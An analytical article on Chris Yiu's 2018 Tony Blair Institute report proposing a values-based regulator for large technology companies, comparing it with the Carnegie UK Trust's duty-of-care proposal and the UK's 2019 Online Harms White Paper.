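# Chris Yiu's "A New Deal for Big Tech": the 2018 proposal for a new kind of technology regulator

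## The report and its account of how the internet changed markets

*A New Deal for Big Tech* is a policy report by Chris Yiu, a British policy researcher trained in economics, on how democratic governments should regulate the largest internet companies. The Tony Blair Institute published it on 1 November 2018. Yiu's main recommendation is a new expert regulator that would hold these companies to agreed values instead of licensing their activities in advance. Yiu bases this recommendation on a long argument about costs and market structure, which also explains why Yiu thinks the older tools of competition policy would fail. The report came out five months before the British government's Online Harms White Paper and does not use that document's central phrase, "duty of care".

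### Author and setting

Yiu took two economics degrees at Cambridge and then went into government. Powerbase's *Chris Yiu*, a profile on a wiki that tracks lobbying, lists him at the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit in 2002, at the Treasury from 2004, then at the consultancy McKinsey, and at the Treasury again in 2010. He ran the digital government unit at the think tank Policy Exchange from 2011 to 2013. Policy Exchange's *Chris Yiu* lists his papers from those years, on subjects such as open data, broadband and a paperless civil service. He then worked at a Scottish charity body and later at Uber, as a general manager. Several of the report's examples of useful innovation under attack come from ride hailing, Uber's business. By the time he spoke to the Internet Society's *Future Thinking* (2019), he was senior policy fellow for technology at the Institute. The conference State of Open Con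 listed him in 2026 as a director of public policy at Meta, Facebook's owner.

The former prime minister Tony Blair formed the Tony Blair Institute in 2016 from the organisations he had founded after leaving office. In its first accounts, for 2017, it reported 221 staff, work in more than 30 countries and turnover of $34.8 million. Much of that work was advising governments abroad. Yiu belonged to the Renewing the Centre team, which wrote policy for centrist politicians of any party. In his foreword to Yiu's first paper for the team, Blair called policy change of this kind "the only way to defeat populism" (Blair, 2017, *Tony Blair Foreword*).

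That first paper, the Tony Blair Institute's *Technology for the Many* (2017), already contained the basic idea of the later report. Yiu wrote that governments treat a systemically important bank differently from a small one, and should place public-interest obligations on "systemically important technology platforms" in the same way. Others were reaching similar conclusions. The think tank Doteveryone (2018) called for an independent technology regulator in May 2018, and in October WILMAP (2018), a Stanford database of internet law, recorded a "wide consensus" in Britain that the rules for companies like Google and Facebook had to change, but little agreement on how.

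Yiu wanted to respond to that backlash without joining it. He argued that populists who had turned against globalisation needed new scapegoats, and that technology companies, with their "West Coast elites", suited both left and right. But he accepted that the companies had brought much of the anger on themselves and that governments had looked away. In *Tony Blair's Foreword to A New Deal for Big Tech*, Blair (2018) agreed that power had become "too concentrated in the hands of too few" but dismissed the populist remedies as knee-jerk or opportunist.

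### From falling costs to a few large firms

The economic argument starts from three falling costs. The cost of producing one more unit falls towards zero because information is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of a program or song leaves just as much for everyone else. Transaction costs fall because buyers can easily find, compare and pay for things. Distribution costs fall because an online service needs no stock, lorries or shop near the customer. The remaining cost is mostly the fixed cost of development before the first user arrives.

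When serving another user costs little or nothing, larger firms have an advantage because they spread their fixed costs over more people. Suppose a service has fixed costs of £10 million a year and no cost for each extra user. With 100,000 users, it must earn £100 a year from each to break even; with 10 million, it needs only £1. The larger firm can charge nothing and fund itself through advertising, which a small rival with the same fixed costs cannot match. Yiu argues that before the internet, most firms did best by differentiating themselves and holding a profitable segment of the market, but that when a firm can reach the whole world at no extra cost, it does better to capture as much of the market as possible.

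Network effects operate on the demand side, making a service more valuable to each user as more people use it. They are direct in a social network, where each new member is someone else to talk to. Data can produce a similar effect, since a search engine with more users has more evidence of which results people want. In a market with several sides, the effect is indirect. More riders attract more drivers to a ride-hailing app, which shortens waiting times and attracts more riders. A firm that grows early therefore becomes both cheaper to run and more attractive to join.

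The report also discusses at length how the same fall in costs helps newcomers. A start-up can rent computing, payments, logistics and marketing from other companies and concentrate on its one idea. Starting a company has become cheap, but growing it to the scale of the leaders is still expensive and technically hard.

The argument is strongest for pure software. Yiu at one point describes marginal, transaction and distribution costs as "eliminated", which is too strong for services with a physical component. A ride-hailing company can add a customer to its database at no cost, but every trip still needs a driver, a car and fuel, and having more riders in Leeds does not shorten waits in Lisbon. Ride-hailing is therefore likely to be less concentrated than search, or at least concentrated differently, city by city.

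### Platforms, aggregators and infrastructure

Yiu complains that the competition debate of 2018 lumped all large technology companies together, even though their business models give them incentives to misbehave in different ways. He sorts the companies into three types and warns that many combine more than one.

A platform is a common architecture on which other firms build products, each with its own relationship to the user. Google's Android, for example, had more than 2 billion active devices at the time. People choose a phone largely for the apps that run on it, so the platform's owner has reason to support outside developers. But the owner also has reason to lock customers in so it can raise prices, and to give its own apps access that competing apps lack.

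An aggregator is powerful because it owns the relationship with users, which lets it set terms for suppliers. Yiu took the idea from the American analyst Ben Thompson and applied it more loosely, to search engines, social networks, ride-hailing apps and others. Aggregators succeed by pleasing users, but once suppliers and advertisers have no other way to reach those users, the aggregator can impose worse terms on them. It also has a motive to buy companies in neighbouring markets before they come between it and its users.

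Infrastructure businesses, such as the online payments processor Stripe, sell other firms a service that those firms would otherwise have to build themselves. Yiu argues that global networks of data centres and warehouses cost so much that no newcomer can compete on equal terms. The market may then be "competitive but not contestable", meaning that existing firms compete with each other but don't fear new entrants.

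The worst problems arise where one company combines different types of business. An app store puts an aggregator on top of a platform, so its owner can see which outside apps sell well and then build the same features into the operating system. An aggregator that lets other merchants use its infrastructure learns which products sell, while the merchants carry the risk of launching them. Yiu also describes the "kill zone", a term then in use for the space around the tech giants in which they buy or crush start-ups.

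### Why the usual remedies fit badly

Despite the abuses he listed, Yiu opposed break-ups and found problems with the other standard remedies. Price controls and service standards would achieve little when users pay little or nothing and like what they get. A horizontal break-up, which would split a social network into competing parts, would destroy some of the scale that makes it worth joining. Vertical separation, which would divide a company at different points in the supply chain, could cut off the profits that fund heavy fixed investment elsewhere. Mandatory interoperability, under which rival networks would have to carry each other's posts as railways carry competing trains, assumes that the product will not change. Even the status update had changed enormously within a few years, and Yiu feared that a compulsory standard would freeze it and entrench the incumbents. He thought published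 software interfaces were more promising, though they would also bring maintenance and security problems.

Yiu concludes that governments should accept scale and protect the conditions in which the next disruptive company can grow. In the Internet Society interview, he likewise said that firms in these markets tend to get large "because they are doing something consumers want".

The objection to price controls applies to only one side of the market. Users pay nothing for a free service, but advertisers pay for it, and developers give app stores a share of their sales. Yiu himself expects companies to gain too much power over these groups. His case against vertical separation is also thin, because he considers the loss of investment funds but not what separation might achieve. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, traces the history of such rules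 and finds that lawmakers had many aims, including fair competition, resilience, media diversity and ease of administration. A company that runs a marketplace and also sells in it has a conflict of interest, and separation removes that conflict without requiring a regulator to detect each abuse.

Yiu's argument is weakest on how easily customers can switch. Yiu has to explain why large technology firms are not natural monopolies like water or electricity companies, for which regulators have long-established tools. Yiu argues that utilities often control costs poorly and neglect innovation, and that their customers can find it prohibitively expensive to leave, whereas in technology "the cost of switching can be trivial" and people commonly use several competing apps. Five days after the report appeared, Andrews (2018), in *Is the tide turning on regulating Facebook and Google?*, argued that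 the two companies are natural monopolies and need a utility regulator.

Installing a rival app is trivial, but leaving a network is harder, for reasons Yiu's own account of network effects explains. Suppose a user values each contact on a service at one unit, and a new service has a better design worth 20 units. With 100 contacts on the old service and 5 on the new one, a user who moves alone gives up 95 units to gain 20. If all of them moved together, everyone would be 20 units better off, but nobody can arrange that. Using both services reduces the problem, and in ride hailing it may nearly solve it, because a rider can check two apps in a minute. On a social network, the second app is of little use until friends join. On a phone platform, Yiu's claim conflicts with his own statement that platform companies have "a strong incentive" to lock consumers in. He also observes that frequent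 upgrades have removed the jumps in performance that used to persuade people to change platform.

Yiu's remarks on data also support the case for interoperability. Many of today's large apps got started by letting people bring their social graph, the map of whom they know, from an older service. Yiu reads the European Union's 2018 data protection law as forbidding this, and worries that it may make the incumbents "unassailable". A year earlier, in *Technology for the Many*, he had written of "irreplicable" data and an "almost unstoppable flywheel". If people stay on a service because their contacts are there, the most direct remedy is to let them take those contacts with them or reach them from outside. His objection to interoperability has to be strong enough to outweigh that. It is a reasonable worry about design, but he gives no example of a compulsory standard doing the damage he predicts.

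Opinion stayed divided in the following months. A review for the British finance minister in March 2019 recommended a new regulator but did not recommend breaking up companies. Netimperative's *Tech giants should 'open up their customer data to others'* (2019) reported that the review also recommended giving users more control over their data. ITIF (2019), an American think tank closer to Yiu's view, replied that the review had not identified any merger that past policy had wrongly allowed.

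### The responses Yiu rejects

Yiu sorts political reactions into three groups. The first is to reject change, usually with help from the firms that stand to lose. His examples are limits on Airbnb backed by hotel groups, limits on Uber and Lyft backed by the taxi lobby, and a clause in Britain's Highway Act of 1835 that was meant to keep livestock off pavements but also stopped shared electric scooters. The second is to shift responsibility for hard choices onto the companies. Successive British home secretaries, including Theresa May, had demanded encryption secure against everyone except the government, and the European Parliament had backed copyright rules that would make companies filter everything users post. The third is to seize the gains to support older industries. Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, proposed a tax on Facebook to pay for local journalism, and Philip Hammond, the Conservative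 chancellor, wanted one on Amazon to help high-street shops.

Yiu argues that all three leave the economics of the internet untouched and will fail because people like the new services too much to give them up. This criticism of the encryption demands is hard to fault, because a weakness that lets the police in also lets criminals in. The first group is less convincing as a single category. Incumbents do lobby for restrictions, but a city may also have its own reasons to limit short lets or traffic, and Yiu, who had recently worked at Uber, says little about those reasons.

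Yiu treats public ownership separately, as the most extreme version of an activist state. He argues that it would transfer a great concentration of power to the government, replacing one set of possible abuses with another, and would weaken the incentive to please customers and to innovate. It would also do nothing about the tendency towards scale, unless the government barred people from rival services or threatened to seize every new idea that caught on. This last point is the most distinctive because it follows directly from the cost argument, which implies that a state-owned network would have the same reasons to grow as a private one.

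### Artificial intelligence in 2018

Yiu called the future of artificial intelligence "the biggest unknown in tech" and discussed it in a few paragraphs that mostly extended his argument about scale. He wrote that only a few organisations could already train new deep-learning models, and named Google, Facebook, Amazon, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Because large services generate data that improves the models, he suggested, an early lead "may be self-perpetuating". He gave no evidence on how much an extra user's data adds once a company has a great deal of it.

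Yiu also saw a limit to transparency. The decisions of a deep-learning system can be much harder to explain than those of a rule-based system, and if no explanation would make sense to a human being, "there may be nothing meaningful to open up". This is slightly at odds with the report's request that companies explain themselves to users and to a regulator.

China made the subject urgent. Yiu thought China's different approach to rights and freedoms could let its firms speed up their research and take the lead. He also thought Beijing was already tying its AI ambitions to the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of investment abroad. Blair judged that China would "very likely" achieve its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Because he expected little global agreement on rules for the internet, he wanted the United States and the European Union to set up parallel regulators.

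## What the report proposed

Yiu's central proposal was what he called a next-generation regulator. It would hold large technology companies responsible for their effects on the public, make sure customers understood what they were signing up for, and press for the repeal of obsolete laws. Yiu described its powers in some detail but left governments to decide which values it would enforce.

### The regulator and its staff

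The regulator would have an independent board and would cover its costs by charging a fee to the companies it oversaw. Yiu wanted it to resemble existing independent regulators and quasi-judicial bodies, which hear evidence and make findings much as courts do. He wanted to keep politicians out of its daily work because he thought a long-term relationship with the industry would be impossible if policy changed whenever a leader took offence.

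Before the regulator opened, governments would write its terms of reference, setting out the values and responsibilities that society expects big technology companies to uphold. They would bring together leaders from technology, politics and civil society, take formal evidence from expert witnesses and ask citizens about their experiences. Yiu hoped this would answer a complaint he described in an interview for FIPP, a media trade association, titled *The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change on making new technologies work*, that technologists were "wielding great power but with little legitimacy". The terms would reflect the aims of protecting freedoms, achieving social justice and promoting innovation, which often conflict. A strict rule against abusive posts, for example, makes it easier for some users to take part but restricts what others may say. Yiu did not rank the aims, leaving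 the hardest choices to the consultation.

Yiu insisted that the regulator match the companies' technical expertise by hiring people who had held senior jobs building and running technology businesses. He accepted that they would be expensive. When the Internet Society asked him in January 2019 whether existing regulators were up to the task, he gave two reasons for creating a new one. The first was that traditional regulators mirror the traditional firms they oversee and would find it just as hard to learn new skills and ways of thinking. The second was that the problems big technology companies cause in different industries have more in common with one another than with the narrow market each company disrupted.

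The second reason is stronger, because a taxi regulator and a hotel regulator may both face an app that controls access to customers without either seeing the pattern across sectors. The first reason mainly supports hiring different people, which an old regulator with enough money could also do. Yiu himself accepted that governments might add parts of the scheme to existing bodies at first, and cited William Perrin's blog post on the question for the Carnegie UK Trust. In the long run he wanted to wind down narrow regulators that technology had made obsolete. The Institute was later more cautious about artificial intelligence. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, which announced a joint paper on British AI law, pointed out that many of the harms an AI regulator would handle already fell within existing regulators' remits.

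Recruiting from industry also brings a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Former executives may share the industry's assumptions or hope to return to it. The levy is less of a worry, as long as companies cannot withhold it. Yiu defended hiring from industry on the grounds that a regulator has to understand technology before it can challenge the people who build it. The Tony Blair Institute's *What next for online harms and regulation?* (2019) similarly presented expert regulators as a protection against "political or industry capture". But expertise doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Yiu's safeguards were mostly against politicians, and he proposed no waiting period before staff could return to industry and no limits on their shareholdings. Yiu later had ties of this kind himself. In 2026 he sat on the Institute's board while working for Meta,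 according to State of Open Con.

### Values instead of permissions

Yiu proposed a regulator that would work by "values and accountability". A company could launch a product without asking, but would have to explain how it had weighed the public interest and would face penalties if it had behaved badly. He contrasted this with the "rules and permissions" of traditional regulators, which he said write down what companies must do and often require approval before a company does anything new. Yiu told the Internet Society that detailed rules had worked well when markets were finite and fairly stable, but that the internet is neither.

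Yiu based his proposal partly on financial regulation. He admired its operational independence, its use of experts from industry, and its forward-looking attention both to important individual firms and to the market as a whole. He did not want its licences, capital requirements, product standards or enormous rule books, although financial regulators use those tools to turn general aims into something they can check. A social network has no calculation comparable to a bank's capital ratio for checking whether it has given enough thought to the well-being of society.

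Companies would have more freedom under this arrangement but less certainty. They would probably ask the regulator what it expected, and it would publish guidance that, after enough decisions, might look much like a rule book. Yiu does not discuss this possibility. It wouldn't defeat his plan, since guidance is easier to revise than legislation, but the new regulator would differ less from older ones than he suggests.

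Yiu did not call his approach "proportionate" or "outcome-based" in 2018, though both terms suit it. He used "proportionately" twice in passing, both times about how companies should apply their own standards and policies, and never used "outcome-based". The Tony Blair Institute described the approach in those terms later, in its November 2019 commentary. It wrote that regulatory standards should "set the outcomes" and that the regulator should assess the processes companies use to reach them, and defended "proportionate regulation".

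### Which companies would be in scope

Yiu wanted the regulator to initially cover only companies with an outsize influence on the world around them. He left the exact boundary open but suggested, as a starting point for debate, companies with more than 50 million monthly active users worldwide, annual revenue above $1 billion, or a market value above $25 billion.

Because the tests are joined by "or", a company would need to pass only one, so the scope is much wider than it looks. Pinterest, the online pinboard service, would be in scope on users alone, with 265 million a month at the end of 2018. Its revenue that year was only $755.9 million, and investors had last valued it at $12.3 billion, according to Fox Business' *6 Key Numbers From Pinterest’s IPO Filing*. The online furniture shop Wayfair would be in scope on revenue, as it reported $6.7 billion in direct retail revenue for 2018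 but only 15.2 million active customers. If Yiu had written "and", both companies would have been outside the scope. By the early 2020s more than 100 internet companies had revenue above $1 billion, which is a large first caseload for a regulator that Yiu wanted to keep manageable.

"Active users" also needs a definition. In its *Final Results for the year to 31 August 2018*, the online clothes shop ASOS counted 18.4 million active customers but 157.2 million visits to its sites in August. Those visits would represent about 52 million users if each came three times that month, or about 39 million if each came four times. ASOS would be in scope on revenue anyway, but for a free service that earns little, the definition could determine whether it is in scope.

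Yiu had a good reason for some threshold. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff that small rivals cannot, and he told the Internet Society he feared badly designed policies that "inadvertently favour large incumbents". He still thought smaller companies had a duty to the public, and he expected ambitious founders to design their businesses with the threshold in mind. But size is a rough guide to the influence that worried him. A small social network can have a large effect on debate in one town or among one group of teenagers, while a large furniture shop has little effect on public debate anywhere.

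### America, Europe and Britain

In his foreword, Blair called for parallel American and European regulators. They would share a forum for analysis and recognise each other's rulings. Yiu thought a single global regulator would be ideal, but doubted that it could keep up with technology.

Yiu argued that the United States and Europe had enough in common to agree on the responsibilities of companies and the rights of consumers. That seems plausible for transparency or acquisitions, but agreeing on speech is harder because the American constitution limits what a regulator could demand of companies that host lawful posts, and European governments restrict some speech that Americans may publish. Mutual recognition would oblige each side to accept findings that its own courts might reject. Yiu offered no mechanism for settling such disputes.

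Britain was about to leave the European Union and would belong to neither jurisdiction. Yiu saw a possible "silver lining" in this, since a country acting alone could move faster and might write rules that companies would adopt worldwide. If Britain stayed close to European policy on issues such as data protection, the two systems could converge again later. A company might well adopt British rules everywhere if they were cheap to follow, but it could just as easily build a separate British version of its service.

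### Responsibilities for companies

Yiu regarded many large technology companies as "de facto regulators" of the markets and communities they run. A social network decides what its users may post, and a ride-hailing app decides who may drive for it. The public regulator would therefore check how well companies regulated their platforms, instead of regulating the platforms itself.

Companies would first have to consult users, governments and civil society when developing their community standards, the rules for what users may post or do, and explain their decisions. Yiu rejected direct votes by users because he thought the trade-offs needed careful deliberation. Companies would then have to enforce the standards consistently and look for problems without waiting for reports. Because mistakes are unavoidable at their scale, they would also have to offer a robust appeals process and publish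 what had gone wrong. Finally, they would have to consider the well-being of users and society when setting strategy, which meant gathering evidence on their products' effects and being ready to defend their choices to the regulator and shareholders.

An imaginary social network with 60 million monthly users shows roughly how the scheme would work. The company consults on a new rule against harassment, publishes the rule with its reasons, and trains moderators and software to apply it. Users can appeal if moderators remove their posts. The company also tests a feature that plays videos one after another, and its own researchers find that teenagers who use it sleep less. Managers launch the feature anyway. They also cut the appeals team, and complaints go unanswered for months.

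The regulator could then audit the company to check whether its policies matched the values in the terms of reference and whether it applied those policies in practice. It would judge the company's systems and processes rather than rule on individual posts, an approach lawyers call procedural regulation. In a footnote on the audit power, Yiu cited the company assessments of the Global Network Initiative, a voluntary body for internet companies and civil-society groups, but he said little about who would carry out the audits or what records auditors could demand. The Institute developed a fuller audit model in 2020. The regulator could also hold inquiries into matters of public interest, such as whether other networks had seen the same effect on sleep.

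Yiu recommended that the regulator presume good faith, so a company that made an honest mistake and quickly corrected it might face no further consequences. If the company had been reckless or negligent, the regulator could fine it or order it to do something, such as answer its appeals. Yiu doubted that fines alone would work. He cited the European Union's €4.3 billion penalty against Google in 2018 and warned that companies may treat even billions as a cost of doing business. If the regulator needed stronger deterrents, it might appoint independent directors to the company's board or restrict its right to operate in a market, temporarily or permanently.

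These are severe penalties for breaching a standard that does not yet exist. Negligence ordinarily means failing to take reasonable care, and recklessness means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, so both depend on what a reasonable company would have done. In the imaginary case, ignoring appeals for months looks negligent by almost any standard. The video feature is much harder to judge, because many adults may enjoy it, the loss of sleep may be small, and competitors may offer the same thing. Yiu left the standard to the terms of reference and argued that companies differ too much for a single rule about features. That is reasonable, but a power to exclude a company from a market needs a clearer test than "values and responsibilities". He also did not explain how a company could appeal against the regulator's findings.

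### Better information for consumers

Yiu compared the regulator's second task to traffic-light labels on food, energy ratings on appliances and key-facts documents for mortgages. Buyers can use these without understanding nutrition or finance, and Yiu wanted something similar for digital services.

Users would get tools to search, control and export the data they had shared with a company, and could see how long the company kept it and who else had access. The company would also summarise what it observed or inferred about them, and update the summary with every major revision of the app. For example, a video service might tell a user that it records how long they watch each clip and uses this to guess their age and interests. Companies would also have to explain in simple terms how they made money, whether from advertising, donations or commissions. A new service funded by investors would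 warn users to expect changes later.

This was more modest than giving people detailed technical disclosures, which Yiu thought would be overkill. He also doubted how much exported data could help competition. He told the Internet Society that it was easy to imagine moving a profile and a picture to another service, but less clear what it would mean to move posts, let alone inferences about a user. The tools would still help people see what a company knew about them, even if they didn't make it easier to leave.

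Yiu also proposed ways to check whether the summaries were true. Each user would have an archive of the commercial advertising aimed at them, including the broad criteria advertisers had used to select them. Political and other non-commercial paid content would go into a public global archive showing who had paid for what. Large services would also have to give academic researchers anonymised data or access through secure environments, with protection for privacy and trade secrets.

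Yiu kept commercial advertising out of the global archive because publishing it would show small businesses' marketing decisions to their competitors. But if an employer shows a job advertisement only to men, no woman will find it in her own archive, and the men who see it won't know that women didn't see it. Researchers with access to data across many users might find the pattern, so research access matters more to this part of the plan than its place at the end of the list suggests.

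### Safe harbours and old laws

For the third task, the regulator could create safe harbours, which protect a company from legal liability if it meets stated conditions. Yiu argued that companies often understand the problems around their services best but hold back from tackling them because doing so might increase their liability. With a safe harbour, a social network could, for example, look harder for illegal content without being penalised for every item it missed.

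In another, more contentious example of his, gig-economy companies would arrange benefits for the people who work through their apps without automatically making them employees. Workers might gain insurance that the companies would otherwise be afraid to offer. But the same arrangement could weaken their claim to holiday pay or a minimum wage, and the report gives them no say in whether the regulator approves it. A time limit and an independent assessment would make the experiment easier to defend.

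The regulator could also recommend that legislatures repeal or rewrite old laws, since it would see the same kinds of problem in several industries. It might recommend opening more government data and requiring large companies to share more of theirs. Elected politicians would still make the final decision.

### Buying potential competitors

Large companies would need the regulator's approval to buy start-ups that might become competitors, and the regulator would refuse unless there was a compelling public-interest case for the deal. This is a strict form of prior permission, a tool that Yiu rejects elsewhere.

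Yiu defends the exception for acquisitions by arguing that regulators have a poor record of judging the boundaries of fast-changing technology markets. By the time they see what an acquisition has done, reversing it may take more money and political effort than it is worth. He was willing to worry less about companies that grew by attracting customers if regulators were more suspicious of those that grew by buying rivals. In the Internet Society interview, he suggested that checks on acquisitions might do more for competition than data portability. Requiring permission in advance makes most sense where a mistake is hard to undo, as it can be with acquisitions. But the same reasoning could apply to other decisions by large companies, and Yiu does not say why only acquisitions should need permission.

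The presumption would also stop many harmless deals. Suppose large companies want to buy ten start-ups, one of which would otherwise become a serious rival, but nobody can tell which. A regulator that has to prove harm will allow all ten purchases, while one that presumes against them will block all ten. Blocking them is worthwhile only if the rival is worth more to the public than the nine other sales. Yiu accepted that losing the chance of an early windfall would discourage some founders and investors, but judged that more start-ups would survive as independent competitors. He did not estimate the size of either effect.

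### Taxing profits where users are

The regulator could also place a big technology company in an alternative corporate-tax regime, which would divide its profits among countries in proportion to its active users in each. Yiu meant this as a stopgap until governments agreed on wider reform. Companies that sell intangible services can easily report their profits in low-tax countries, but they can't move their users there. He wanted to tax profits rather than sales, so that a company investing heavily and making no profit would owe nothing.

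Choosing users instead of revenue matters a great deal. For example, a hypothetical company makes a profit of £100 million from two countries that both tax profits at 20%.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Active users | 20 million | 80 million |
| Revenue | £800 million | £200 million |
| Tax if users determine the split | £4 million | £16 million |
| Tax if revenue determines the split | £16 million | £4 million |

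The company pays £20 million either way, but the countries would disagree sharply about which method was fair. Country B could argue that most of the people who make the service valuable live there, and Country A could reply that its customers and advertisers provide most of the money.

Real companies' revenue can be just as unevenly spread across countries. Fortune (2019) reported that Pinterest earned $3.16 from each of its 82 million American users and nine cents from each of its 184 million users abroad. The United States had 31% of the users and about 94% of the revenue. Pinterest was losing money, so Yiu's regime would have collected nothing from it, but Facebook was very profitable and had a similar imbalance. According to AdExchanger's *Facebook’s ARPU Grows Like Gangbusters And Its Stock Soars Despite The Scandals*, Facebook earned $34.86 per user in the United States and Canada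 in the last quarter of 2018, compared with a worldwide average of $7.37.

If global agreement proved impossible, Yiu wanted North American and European countries to harmonise their tax rates and apportion profits among themselves by users. The plan needed the support of the United States, which would have had the most to lose from apportioning profits by users rather than revenue. Yiu also did not explain what would happen to the profits attributable to users in countries outside the coalition. He let the regulator decide whether to move a company into the new regime, although legislatures normally decide who pays which taxes. A regulator with that discretion could threaten a company with a larger tax bill to win concessions on unrelated matters.

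## How the proposal compared with the duty of care in the Online Harms debate

The British debate over online regulation in 2019 centred on a duty of care rather than Yiu's proposal. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, had been developing the idea since February 2018 for the Carnegie UK Trust, a charity that works on well-being. They started from the harm people suffer on social media, whereas Yiu started from the power of a few large companies, and they arrived at a narrower but firmer obligation.

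### A duty modelled on workplace safety

Woods and Perrin (2019), in *Internet Harm Reduction*, proposed that social media platforms should owe their users a statutory duty of care, which would require them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. They took the model from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their staff from risk. Employers work out how to do this and a regulator checks, so the Act does not try to list every dangerous machine or chemical.

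Carnegie UK Trust's *Response to The Online Harms White Paper* (2019) argues that a duty of care should apply to the internet because a platform is a public space built by a company. "Every pixel" a user sees results from the company's decisions about software, terms of service and moderation, and people behave differently on different services because companies design those services differently. The owner of a building already owes a duty of care to the people who use it, and Woods and Perrin thought the owner of an online space should too.

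A company would first assess the risks of its service, including those from planned software changes, and share the assessment with the regulator, which could criticise it. The company would then draw up a plan to reduce those risks, and the riskiest companies would have to agree their plans with the regulator. Online services change too fast for long controlled trials, so companies would also have to act on early signs of harm without waiting for proof. This approach is attractive because Parliament would only have to define the aim. The same wording could cover services not yet invented, and the companies that cause harm would bear the cost of preventing it.

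If a social network's researchers found that an autoplay feature made teenagers sleep less, Yiu's proposal would have required its managers to consider that evidence and be ready to defend launching the feature anyway. A duty of care would have required them to act on the evidence, perhaps by switching the feature off at night for younger users, and a regulator can test whether managers acted more easily than whether they considered the evidence.

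The workplace comparison has limits. In *The Online Harms White Paper*, their response to the government's plan, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2019) gave the example of a loose floorboard. An employer who sees one has it fixed without first working out whether somebody will break a leg or only twist an ankle. But nobody loses anything when a floorboard is fixed. If a platform reduces the reach of angry political posts, it may spare some readers distress, but the people who wrote the posts lose part of their audience. The comparison works much better for a feature that lets adult strangers message children, because restricting it takes little from anyone else.

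Yiu cited Perrin and Woods's *Who should regulate to reduce harm in social media services?* (2018), a blog post from the series in which they set out the duty of care. He used it only in discussing whether to rely on existing regulators.

### The Lords' Digital Authority

In March 2019 the House of Lords Communications Committee proposed a third approach in its report *Regulating in a Digital World*. It wanted a Digital Authority to coordinate the existing regulators, look for gaps between them and recommend new powers where the regulators needed them. More than a dozen bodies already had some responsibility for the online world, but none oversaw all of it. The committee also supported a duty of care, enforced by Ofcom, the communications regulator. According to Carnegie UK Trust (2024), Woods had described the Carnegie work to the committee in April 2018. The Trust later listed the committee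 among the bodies it had influenced.

The Lords and Yiu both thought the same problems kept appearing in different sectors. The Lords' remedy was cheaper and less disruptive, since the data protection regulator, for instance, would keep its staff, powers and case law. But a regulator with other priorities may be slow to act on a problem the coordinator has found. Yiu's single body would avoid this, though it would have to become expert in speech, taxis, mergers and corporate tax at roughly the same time.

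### The White Paper

The UK Government's *Online Harms White Paper*, published on 8 April 2019, proposed a statutory duty of care and an independent regulator to enforce it. Companies would have to take reasonable steps to keep their users safe and to protect anyone else whom activity on their services might harm, such as a woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her on a site she has never used. The regulator would publish codes of practice, and a company could depart from a code if it could show that its own method worked at least as well.

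The plan covered some lawful material as well as crime. Ministers listed 23 harms, from terrorism and child sexual abuse to cyberbullying, disinformation and the advocacy of self-harm, and promised stricter requirements for the illegal ones. The list included children's "excessive screen time", although the government said elsewhere in the document that it did not expect the regulator to set requirements on screen time because the evidence was too weak.

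The government's best argument was that a duty of care would give companies a legal reason to look for problems and improve the systems that caused them. Under the law at the time, a platform became liable for illegal content only if it knew about the content and failed to remove it quickly, so it had little legal reason to do either. The codes would also set out roughly what the regulator expected, which Yiu's values would not.

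| | Yiu's scheme (2018) | White Paper (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | The largest technology companies first, whatever their business | Services of any size where users interact, or share or find user-generated content |
| Harms | No list; a general duty to act in the public interest | An initial list of 23, excluding harms to organisations, data protection breaches, hacking and the dark web |
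| Source of standards | Values settled by consultation, plus companies' own community standards | A duty in statute, plus the regulator's codes of practice |
| Regulator | A new body, perhaps starting inside existing ones | New or existing; Ofcom a strong candidate for an interim period |
| Sanctions | Fines, orders, independent directors, limits on operating in a market | Fines and public notices; consultation on blocking services, disrupting business and making managers liable |
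| Competition | Approval needed to buy potential competitors | Left to a separate review |
| Tax | Profits divided among countries by active users | Not covered |

The two schemes overlap less than their shared language of accountability suggests. The government's plan would cover a discussion forum with 5,000 members, but Yiu's would not. A large payments company would fall under Yiu's scheme but probably not the government's. Both could cover a furniture shop like Wayfair, Yiu's because of its revenue and the government's because of its customer reviews.

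Leaving out competition matters more than leaving out tax. The UK Government cited a Doteveryone survey in which nearly half of respondents said they had to sign up to online services even if they had concerns about them. A duty of care might make those services safer, but it would not give people alternatives. The government was considering competition separately, so the omission was more a division of labour than an oversight, but Yiu was right that the two problems are connected.

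The two schemes were closer on sanctions. The government's option of blocking a service in Britain would have much the same effect as Yiu's restriction on operating in a market. To change behaviour inside a company, Yiu would have put an outsider on the board, while the government considered making senior managers personally liable. The government was more careful about the regulator itself. It promised to look at rules on staff who move between the regulator and the industry, and it consulted on how companies could appeal, two matters that Yiu had left open.

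These similarities don't show that Yiu influenced the White Paper, which does not mention his report. It does not mention the Carnegie work either, but that connection is easier to see because the government used the same central phrase, "duty of care", and, as Woods and colleagues observed, borrowed language from the same 1974 Act.

### Objections to the White Paper

Free-speech organisations, including Open Rights Group and Index on Censorship, feared that a vague duty backed by heavy fines would lead companies to remove lawful speech. Some lawyers argued that duties of care in the physical world mostly concern injury, and that the owner of a building is not normally responsible for what visitors say to one another.

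The fear about removal was that companies would delete harmless posts to avoid fines. Suppose a company's moderators have 1,000 borderline posts and expect a regulator to regard 50 as harmful, without knowing which. If the company risks a fine for leaving up those 50 and risks nothing for deleting the other 950, its safest course is to delete them all. The government answered that the regulator would have a duty to protect freedom of expression and that users could appeal against removals. The regulator's duty does not by itself change the company's incentive to delete. Appeals change it only if they are quick and the regulator penalises companies that ignore them.

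Woods and colleagues in the Carnegie group also objected that the government had organised its draft codes around 11 types of content, so a company would have to decide which type a post belonged to before it knew which code applied. They said the drafts focused on taking posts down, when the duty was meant to make companies design safer services. They opposed letting the Home Secretary draft or approve codes about speech, even on terrorism, and thought it was a mistake to leave out economic harm. The Carnegie UK Trust cited a parliamentary estimate that online fraud cost £10 billion a year, with about 2 million cyber-related fraud incidents in the previous year.

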